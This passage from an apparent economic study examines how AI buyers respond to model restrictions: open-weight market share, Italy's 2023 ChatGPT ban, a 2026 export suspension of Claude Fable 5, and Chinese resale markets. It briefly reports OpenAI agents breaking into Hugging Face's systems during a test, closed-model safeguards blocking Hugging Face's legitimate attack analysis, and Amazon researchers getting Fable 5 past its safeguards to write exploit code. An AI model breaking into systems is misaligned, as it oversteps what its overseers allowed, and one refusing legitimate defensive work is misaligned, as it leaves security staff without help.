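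The last row comes from the survey of American companies, which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 AI decision-makers at those companies, who together control more than $4 billion in AI spending.

| Sample | Period | Open-weight share of tokens (%) | Open-weight share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
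| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21 | 4 |
| OpenRouter | Late September 2026 | 60 | 26 |
| Vercel AI Gateway | August 2026 | 56 | 14 |
| Vercel AI Gateway | September 2026 | 71 | 23 |
| Survey of US companies | September 2026 | 19 | 4 |

The survey's two shares are consistent with its prices. If 19 percent of tokens are priced at $0.13 and 81 percent at $0.70, the cheaper tokens account for about 4 percent of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which benefits if buyers believe the market prefers closed models, but it has also invested in OpenRouter.

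The survey's 19 percent is much lower than the marketplaces' figures because the survey samples different customers. Developers join OpenRouter to switch between models. A large company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's data. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't appear there either.

Menlo Ventures (2025) found that open-weight models' share of companies' AI workloads fell from 19 to 13 percent in 2025, and blamed the drop on weaker performance, difficult deployment and wariness of buying from Chinese companies. The later report gives 11 percent for the end of 2025 and 19 percent for 2026. If the measures are comparable, the past year's rise has only returned the share to its earlier level.

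The suppliers have changed, though, and Chinese models now account for 89 percent of the surveyed companies' spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61 percent, while Meta's Llama, the most used Western model, accounts for 7 percent. On OpenRouter, Chinese laboratories had 73 percent of all tokens in the week to 3 December and American ones had 19 percent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

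Use of closed models has still grown. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of the top American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens after R1 came out, even as they lost share. Among companies in the Menlo survey, use of closed models grew 12-fold in a year, and use of open-weight models grew 22-fold.

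Ramp, a payments company, can see which AI suppliers its American business customers pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8 percent of the firms that bought AI in June used platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models. Of those, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, against $10.59 for all AI-buying firms. Heavy users' total spending rose, which Ramp interprets as a sign that cheap models let them do more with AI.

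The Manhattan Institute cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, in which Chinese models had 41 percent of downloads and American models 36.5 percent between February 2025 and February 2026. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, because one download can serve a million customers or none, and an automated system may download the same model every day. Hugging Face also lists more than 151,000 models that people have made from Alibaba's Qwen. That is better evidence that people are working with the weights, but it doesn't show how many of those models anyone uses.

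Closed developers still earn far more revenue than their open-weight competitors. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, or more than $5 billion a month. DeepSeek took in about $70.7 million in the first seven months of the year, or about $10 million a month. Comparing closed developers with hosts is fairer, since hosts earn most of what customers spend on open-weight models. Fireworks, one of the largest specialist hosts, said in July that its annual rate of revenue had passed $1 billion. Revenue still understates the use of open-weight models, because a company that runs its own copy pays for chips and electricity instead of paying a host.

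In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Lambert relies mainly on figures for the specialist hosts Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, because Amazon and Microsoft, which probably host a lot of open-weight use, don't seem to report it separately.

Consumers are another separate market. American models had 81 percent of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported by UA.News. People who use a chatbot on their phones rarely see a price per token, and many pay nothing.

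### Why buyers passed over cheaper models

To explain why open-weight models had so few users in 2025, Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's daily prices and token counts with benchmark scores. Weighted by use, open-weight models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90 percent as well on the science test GPQA. Many users paid for a closed model when an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher, though in other cases a buyer might reasonably pay six times as much for a better score.

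Nagle and Yue then calculated that average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent if all those users had switched. Across the whole market, that would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion depending on the estimate of the market's size. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of that market. They argue that the true figure is probably larger because OpenRouter's users are more open to switching than most buyers.

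They assume that the higher-scoring model is the better one. Open-weight models are further behind on unpublished tests than on public ones, so some of the closed models that looked worse were probably better at the customers' work. A cheaper model can also end up costing more if it fails more often, because somebody has to notice each failure and run the task again. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the calculation also leaves out the cost of switching. Some of the $24.8 billion therefore pays for things that benchmarks don't measure.

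But some of it may have been habit, because open-weight models have since tripled their share of OpenRouter's tokens. Better models and the growth of software agents, which use huge numbers of tokens on routine steps, probably account for much of the increase. Nagle and Yue's data can't separate these causes.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, written by the company and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared models' prices with their use and found that a model 10 percent cheaper than another had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This comparison is a poor guide to what happens when a price changes, because better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. It implies that an 83 percent fall in price would raise use by about a tenth. According to UA.News, the average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell by 83 percent between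 early January and mid-November 2026, and use rose 44-fold. That is far more than the comparison would predict, though most of the growth must have had causes other than price.

### What customers pay extra for

Customers mostly pay for a closed model when the work is hard. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies that use cheap models for summaries, data extraction and customer service and keep premium ones for their most difficult problems. Some companies split a single job, using an expensive model to plan it and cheaper ones to carry it out. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models accounted for 69.5 percent of its customers' spending in October, slightly more than in September.

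In July, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending there. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks Fable 5's price has reached the most the market will bear. Kitson reports that Vercel's customers were moving from Fable 5 to the cheaper Opus 5. So customers who give up the best closed model often move to a cheaper closed one, which the same rules cover.

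Reliability is another reason for buyers to stay with closed models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosted open-weight models in late 2025. List prices for the same model were fairly close, but hosts differed widely in speed, how much text they accepted and how they handled errors. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that answer quality also differed between hosts, and that these differences depended on the task and changed over time. A buyer can save money by testing hosts continually, but that takes staff. Closed models have fewer sellers, so they vary less in these ways.

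A company that buys Claude gets a contract with Anthropic and support when the service fails. If it runs an open-weight model itself, it has to find and fix the faults, and it has no supplier to share the blame with when the model gives a client bad advice. Nagle told Eastwood that worries about regulation and security are easier to settle with a closed model. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models in mid-2026, though GLM-5.2 had entered the top five, according to *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* (许, 2026).

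Chinese models also raise security concerns. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the security firm CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The institute adds that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor. Buyers who can't inspect how a model was trained may still decide that the savings aren't worth the risk.

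A company that hosts a large model itself has to pay for the machines even when they are idle. Adapting a model also takes rare skills. Only 10 percent of the AI developers in the Menlo survey did further training on an open-weight model, up from 6 percent a year earlier, and 91 percent of that group relied on an outside partner.

### Why companies leave

Price is the most common reason to leave a frontier model, and it matters most to companies whose product is AI. 许 reports that Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. A co-founder of Fireworks, which profits from such moves, told a conference that an expensive model makes sense for launching a product, but that adapting a cheaper one starts to pay once the product has 10,000 to 100,000 users, when the bill can reach $10,000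 to $100,000 a month.

Other companies want a model they can modify. Thomson Reuters, whose business includes legal research, built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, which it had used Claude for. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further and said the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work. This is Harvey's own claim, but it is plausible because a weaker general model can outperform a stronger one on a narrow subject it has been trained on. Both companies used to build on closed models, but Nolan reports that Ramp saw no fall in overall spending on OpenAI or Anthropic when they switched.

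Some hospitals, banks and other organizations with confidential records run open-weight models themselves to keep their data private, though Nagle told Eastwood that companies often fear an open model will make their data public. Renting the model from a host gives up much of the privacy advantage. Fireworks, one such host, disclosed two intrusions in autumn 2026 in which attackers reached the data of several customers, including Uber and Notion.

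Some customers fear losing access again, as they did for three weeks when export controls took Fable offline. An open-weight model is available from many hosts, and a company with its own copy doesn't need a host. Access to new versions is less certain. The Economist reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models, perhaps including downloads.

Safeguards can also drive away legitimate customers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong. The Manhattan Institute reports that when Hugging Face's security staff asked closed models to help analyse the attack, safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

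### Governments that build on Chinese weights

Governments use open-weight models for some of the same reasons. Few countries have a laboratory that can train a frontier model, and building a national model from someone else's weights costs far less. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples from countries friendly to the United States. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese laboratory Abeja built another Geniac model on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen.

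These governments aren't avoiding regulation, and they don't depend on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's servers. If China stops publishing new weights, they can keep using the ones they have, but they would have to improve an ageing model themselves or switch to another base model. They also inherit whatever the original developer trained into the weights, and further training may not remove all of it. They now have an interest in the supply of Chinese weights, which makes them less likely to support a ban.

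### How much of this is leakage

Very little of this evidence measures leakage, because most of the competition is about price. In July, Fable cost $2.71 more per task than DeepSeek's best model, and the cost of a rule would have to be large to matter next to that difference. Customers who moved routine work to DeepSeek to save that money don't count as leakage.

Governments can also reach many customers of open-weight models through the companies that host them. Walker reports that hosts headquartered in the United States serve 44 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter's users send to Chinese-built models. About two thirds of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens run on Chinese models, so Chinese models on hosts based elsewhere handle roughly a fifth of all OpenRouter tokens.

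Market data are least informative about the users whom safety rules most need to stop. Someone who downloads an uncensored model and runs it at home doesn't use OpenRouter, pay a host or answer surveys. Even for ordinary customers, the data show what they bought but not why. Hugging Face's security staff left closed models because of a safeguard and Lindy left because of cost, but both switches would appear as more tokens for an open-weight model. To separate these motives, researchers need a case in which access changes suddenly but prices don't.

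## What users did when access was banned

When a government cuts off access to a product overnight, its price and quality stay the same, so what users do next is better evidence of how they respond to a restriction than a year of sales figures. That evidence still needs a comparison, because holidays and new releases also change usage from week to week.

Economists usually compare people under a ban with similar people outside it, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers averaged 10 pieces of work a week before a ban and 9 during it, while French programmers went from 10 to 11. The French increase suggests that the Italians would also have reached 11 without the ban, so the ban reduced their output by two pieces a week, not one. The method works only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers can't observe that,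 but they can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before the ban.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, answered the authority's concerns and restored the service on 28 April. Economists have studied these weeks using GitHub, because it records the time of every public code change.

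*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. On a typical day, 2.4 percent of users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release, meaning a finished version of a program that others can install. The ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points in Italy over its first two working days. The paper's summary describes this as a fall of around 50 percent in Italian output, but these users' total activity didn't fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no change. The estimate is imprecise, since its margin of error includes both a fall of a tenth and a fall of nine tenths. Over the next three working days the difference was a quarter as large, too small to distinguish from zero.

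Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant effect on overall output. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer of the bug reports and requests on their projects. Less experienced developers, whose accounts were opened in 2017 or later, became about a tenth more likely to do productive work on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

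Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners' output rose without ChatGPT because the 2023 version often wrote faulty code, which took them a long time to spot and repair. They also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. After they corrected for testing many outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance, the rise in accepted changes held up well, but the rise in output was only weakly significant on one of their three definitions and not significant on the other two.

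Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They measured output by counting the projects each developer started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. Italian output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of accounts, it fell by 15.2 percent and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. The output of more experienced developers didn't change significantly.

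Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The newest quarter of accounts is a less experienced group than everyone who joined since 2017, and a count of changes gives more weight to very active developers than a record of whether someone did anything that day. Study length doesn't explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at the first week, nearly the same days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Output in their data also didn't recover steadily. Compared with the last week before the ban, it was down 7.9 percent in the first week, about 1 percent in the third and 7.4 percent in the fourth.

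The average loss to Italian developers was therefore small, between nothing and 6 percent. The effect on beginners is unsettled. Neither team could tell who had been using ChatGPT, so these averages include many developers who lost nothing because they had never used it.

### How Italians got around the block

The easiest way to keep using ChatGPT during Italy's ban was a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another country, making them appear to be there. Instructions circulated online immediately. To measure the response, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a blend of other EU countries that had followed the same trend before the ban.

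On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than in the artificial Italy. The increase averaged 20.6 points over the week and had mostly faded by Thursday, as one would expect if people found what they wanted and stopped looking. Google scores searches relative to all searches in the country, so the points don't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

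Because people who search for a tool may not use it, Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from by passing it through volunteers' computers. Italian use of Tor's ordinary entry points didn't change, but use of its "bridges", which are kept off public lists to make them harder for firewalls to identify, rose by about 9 percent and stayed up all week. They had no daily data on VPN use, and in their 2024 paper they call the evidence of circumvention tentative.

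Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs barely affected their results, because few people would have had one in the first week and that week's results match the rest. But Italians searched for VPNs most during the first week, which weakens this check. If many developers did get around the block, the studies understate how much ChatGPT was worth to them.

Few Italians could have switched to another chatbot. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Google's Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, both after the ban, though Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the two were available. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. To look for switching, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2 percent in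 the supported languages and 8.5 percent in the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

The Italian ban is therefore evidence about evasion more than about competition between models. People who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still using OpenAI's model, with its refusals and filters in place, so their evasion would do little damage to a rule against harmful answers. But the Italian authority was concerned about personal data, and these users went on giving OpenAI the same data as before.

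### Countries where ChatGPT was never on offer

Some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, have gone without official access to ChatGPT for years. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of its use in preprints, the papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them. They trained a program on abstracts from before and after ChatGPT had polished them, so that it could recognise word choices typical of early versions of the chatbot, such as "delve". By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in roughly one preprint in eight, and more often in those from countries without official access.

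This doesn't mean that blocking a product makes people use it more. Many scientists in the blocked countries write in English as a second language, so they have more reason to want help with their prose. Without the block, use there might have been higher still. The program detects a style of writing, so it can't show how an author got access or whether a co-author abroad polished the text. The study does show that the restriction came nowhere near stopping use among scientists. Resale services are one likely route, since most authors whose code relied on them worked in places such as China.

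Older research on Chinese internet censorship suggests that it matters whether a ban is sudden. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite Hobbs and Roberts (2018), who found that Chinese users turned to circumvention tools when the government abruptly blocked Instagram. They also cite an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), in which randomly chosen internet users in China who were given a way around censorship sought out more uncensored information only when the researchers also encouraged them. People who lose something they use every day have a reason to look for a way back to it, which people who never had it may lack. Scientists who want to publish in English seem to have had enough reason to look for a way back.

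### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American suspension of June 2026 differed from other bans because users could not get around it with a VPN. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the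 models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working.

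A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After reviewing the report, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and that all the models it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, a foreign intelligence service could still use a Chinese model during the suspension to get the same results that this technique got from Fable 5.

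The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. The 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, describes the order as a significant new application of these powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells AI tools to lawyers and has staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It called the damage immediate, irreparable and a threat to its existence, according to TMTPost's *Fable 5解禁后的众生相* (2026).

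The government lifted its controls in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, no longer needed a licence. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

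Fable 5 came back with more restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which then go to Opus 4.8. For the first week, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits to use it. TMTPost describes a programmer who complained of paying $321 for a job when Opus 4.8 did three quarters of it. Users who left Fable in July may therefore have been reacting to the new filter or billing rather than the suspension.

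### Where the traffic went

Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that Z.AI launched GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model, one day after Anthropic cut off Fable. Shen also reports that Z.AI's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while advertising his own model's openness. GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter on 16 June.

An independent blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), collected OpenRouter's figures for these weeks and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's share. The table gives each developer's percentage of the tokens users sent to models on OpenRouter.

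| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.AI | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Google and OpenAI | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell 3.1 points between the second and fourth weeks of June. The second week's share was unusually high because customers were trying out Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, the drop was 1.5 points. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so Anthropic's traffic was still about a fifth higher in the last week of June than in the first.

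Z.AI seems to have gained share mainly from other Chinese developers. The five Chinese developers in the table had 66.8 percent of the tokens in the first week of June and 65.8 percent in the last. The zeros for Z.AI are misleading because the weekly figures seem to count only GLM-5.2, and Z.AI's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 2 percent of the traffic.

The daily figures are a better test of whether people who lost Fable 5 turned to Z.AI. Fable 5 went offline on the evening of Friday 12 June, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 didn't appear on OpenRouter until the following Tuesday. If those users had been switching to Z.AI, use of its older model should have risen in between.

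| Date | GLM-5.1 (billion tokens) | GLM-5.2 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12 June, daily average | 63 | 0 |
| Saturday 13 June | 42 | 0 |
| Sunday 14 June | 36 | 0 |
| Monday 15 June | 50 | 0 |
| Tuesday 16 June | 232 | 30 |
| Wednesday 17 June | 346 | 255 |
| Thursday 18 June | 224 | 297 |
| Friday 19 June | 67 | 265 |
| 22–30 June, daily average | about 30 | about 300 |

Use of GLM-5.1 fell over the weekend and was still below its average on Monday, the first working day without Fable. Traffic to Z.AI rose only when GLM-5.2 arrived. Oddly, use of the older GLM-5.1 also jumped on the 16th and 17th. Programming tools may have sent requests to it automatically just after GLM-5.2 came out, or people may have picked the wrong version. The public totals don't show which happened, but the timing ties the jump to Z.AI's release rather than the suspension.

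There are other reasons to doubt that the suspension had much effect. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many companies to have built anything on it. Customers who had tried it could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had presumably been using the week before. GLM-5.2 would have attracted users anyway, because it was a new model near the frontier at a tenth of Fable 5's price per token. The saving per task was smaller, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens in one comparison where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

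The suspension may still have helped GLM-5.2 once it was available. News reports linked the two stories, and some developers who might have ignored another Chinese release probably tried this one because they had just lost an American model. Shen quotes an analyst, Lizzi Lee, who took the rally in Zhipu's shares as proof that investors saw the suspension as an opportunity for the company, although they were also reacting to a strong new product. OpenRouter could test the effect by checking whether accounts that had used Fable 5 moved to GLM-5.2 more often than similar accounts that hadn't. Without that comparison, the release most likely caused nearly all of the rise in usage, and the suspension added some publicity.

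Even users who switched mostly seem to have added a model and kept the old one. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes another analyst, Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". This fits Ramp's figures for the same month, in which nearly all companies that paid for platforms offering open-weight models also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Bans inside companies

Employers ban AI tools too, usually to keep confidential material out of them. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69 percent suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited tools. The figure counts organisations, so a company with one disobedient employee among 10,000 could be included. It also combines suspicion with knowledge, and security staff may miss use on private phones or suspect more use than there is. The survey is good evidence that some employees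 break company bans, but it doesn't show how many.

Companies can block websites and VPNs on their own machines but not on their employees' personal devices. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor, so evasion in Italy may have happened mainly on personal devices. That would explain why, in their first paper, only developers who listed an organisation published fewer releases. Another possible explanation is that these developers were the ones who used ChatGPT for work before the ban.

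Workers who switch to a private account usually still use the same kind of closed model, but they lose any protection the employer's contract provided. The company's data are then less safe than if it had bought a licence, though the developer's safeguards still apply.

### How far a ban resembles a rule

Most AI rules make a product slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests, and users respond to that differently than to a ban. In the earlier example, a user with a $100 task was $18.20 better off with the regulated model than with the open-weight one. A ban forces that user to switch, while a safety rule that costs $5 a task does not. The rush to VPNs in Italy is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary customers would leave over paperwork or a month's delay, though it is a better guide to what people do when a model refuses their request.

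Each ban studied so far also affected only one company. Italians lost ChatGPT but could still use Copilot, and Fable's users could still use every other American model. In both cases the nearest substitute was another closed product under much the same rules. If a government restricted all frontier models, those substitutes would disappear too, and open-weight models would be the best lawful option left. More people would probably switch to open-weight models then than moved to GLM-5.2 in June.

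Users react more strongly to a ban than they would to a mild rule, and a ban on one product does not show where they would go if the rule covered every product. These two problems bias estimates in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

The bans were also too short to show how companies would respond. The longest lasted four weeks, while companies take months to change suppliers. TMTPost reports that some startups began to reconsider building on closed models after the Fable suspension, because a government could take the model away without notice. If they do switch, the effect will appear long after access returned, when falling prices and better models will also be influencing what companies choose. A later rise in open-weight models' market share can't be attributed to the three-week suspension in June without knowing what these companies would otherwise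 have bought.

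## Field studies of grey and black markets

The bans described so far were short, but mainland China has lacked official access to the leading American models long enough for a trade in resold access to develop. Criminals in many countries also buy AI services that sellers promise will never refuse a request. Researchers have studied both markets by reading advertisements, talking to participants and buying samples. They have learned how the markets work but much less about their size, because outsiders cannot count the customers.

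### How resale works in China

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published the fullest description of services that resell foreign AI models in China on the website ChinaTalk in May 2026. Qian uses Claude as the example because Anthropic does more than its rivals to keep Chinese users out, and Chinese programmers particularly want its models. Customers pay the resale service in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and its server outside China connects to Claude through accounts registered in countries where Claude is sold.

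The resale service depends on account suppliers, who register or buy accounts in bulk and arrange foreign payment. The service spreads its customers' requests over a pool of these accounts and replaces the ones that Anthropic closes. Its customers include programmers, students, professors and companies, as well as smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so the suppliers and customers remain when Anthropic shuts down one operator. Qian reports that a replacement can be running within hours.

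*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a similar chain, though many operators ran both the pool of accounts and the service that customers see. Almost all of the services Lenhard examined used one of two free programs that ordinary companies also use to manage their own AI accounts, so new resellers don't have to write much software.

Anthropic has made its models harder to access several times. It asks for a phone number, a foreign bank card and a matching billing address, and since September 2025 it has refused companies more than half owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian argues that each barrier has created business for people who sell a way past it. Some of them trade in the identity data of people in poorer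 countries, who may later be blamed for fraud committed in their names. In May, Qian still found access for sale at about a tenth of the official price, but the identity checks were only weeks old and applied to some users.

Estimates of the market's size are weak. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, citing one occupant, that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean newspaper's figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide without explaining how they were counted. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Chinese traffic passing through Singapore could explain this, but so could the city's many technology and finance companies.

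### Why the price can fall to a tenth

Resale services usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from the developer, according to Qian. That is about 15 cents at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, and some services charge 10 or even 5 cents. Lenhard, writing on a security vendor's blog, lists 49 services, the cheapest of which had a median discount of 97.8 percent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2 cents on the dollar. Lenhard's figures are advertised prices collected by a vendor, so they are better treated as leads than as measurements.

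Even Qian's figures are far below what the economic theory of illegal goods seemed to predict. In the earlier example, a reseller paid the developer's full price of $2.75 per task, lost one task in five to account closures and had to charge $4.06. A reseller who charges a tenth of the official price receives about $0.28 per task. If it still loses one task in five and spends $0.05 on evasion, it can pay at most $0.17 for the task, or 6 percent of the official price. The formula can still be right, but a reseller who survives at these prices can't be buying access on normal terms.

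Qian describes three explanations, known in the trade as "one fish, three meals". The simplest is that resellers get real access cheaply. They collect the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, buy other customers' unused allowances, and use university and company discounts. They also split flat-price subscriptions. Heavy users of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan get tokens that would cost far more than $200 at the pay-as-you-go price. A reseller who charges a tenth of that price must get $2,000 of use from each plan to break even. Some accounts also run on stolen or fraudulent cards and cost the reseller almost nothing. Qian could not establish how common these are, and IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that the forum users who made this accusation offered no evidence of its scale.

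Developers could therefore shrink part of this market through pricing, without checking anyone's identity. A subscription is worth splitting only if it includes much more use than the same money would buy in tokens. In July, Anthropic made subscribers buy credits for Fable 5. Whatever its reasons, this probably made Fable 5 harder to resell at a tenth of the price.

The other two explanations are that customers get less than they pay for, and that the reseller earns money from their data.

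### What customers get

The audit by the German research centre CISPA suggested that some resellers send requests to a cheaper model and label the answers as Claude's. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested stronger models and more services in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 services, ten of which charged less than the developers and ten the same or more.

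For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the real model answered reliably and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked every service and the developer's own interface each question five times, and flagged a service if its accuracy clearly differed from the developer's. They flagged seven of the ten cheap services and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the link between price and quality is likely but not certain.

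The flags cover both large and small differences. One cheap service's version of Opus 5 answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, against 100 percent for the official model, and it did about as badly when Wu and colleagues retested it 11 to 18 days later. Another service was flagged for an accuracy 5.6 percentage points below the official model's, but the difference had disappeared by the second test. Of the 35 service-model pairs that they tested twice, seven gained or lost a flag between tests. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they didn't measure how often an official model would gain or lose a flag when compared with itself.

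A service can also cheat without being flagged. Wu and colleagues simulated a service that secretly answered some questions with a cheaper model. When a quarter of Astra's answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test flagged the service only 4 percent of the time. When the same share came from Claude Haiku 4.5 or a small GLM model, the test flagged it every time.

For identical requests, five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface did. If a customer sends 1,000 tokens to a service that charges a tenth of the official rate, 4,200 extra tokens raise the input cost to about half the official price, and 60,000 raise it to about six times the official price. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the service adds to each request or false accounting, and the customer can't tell which. Wu and colleagues could read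 the account balance at six services, and all six charged exactly for the usage they reported, including one that reported extra tokens.

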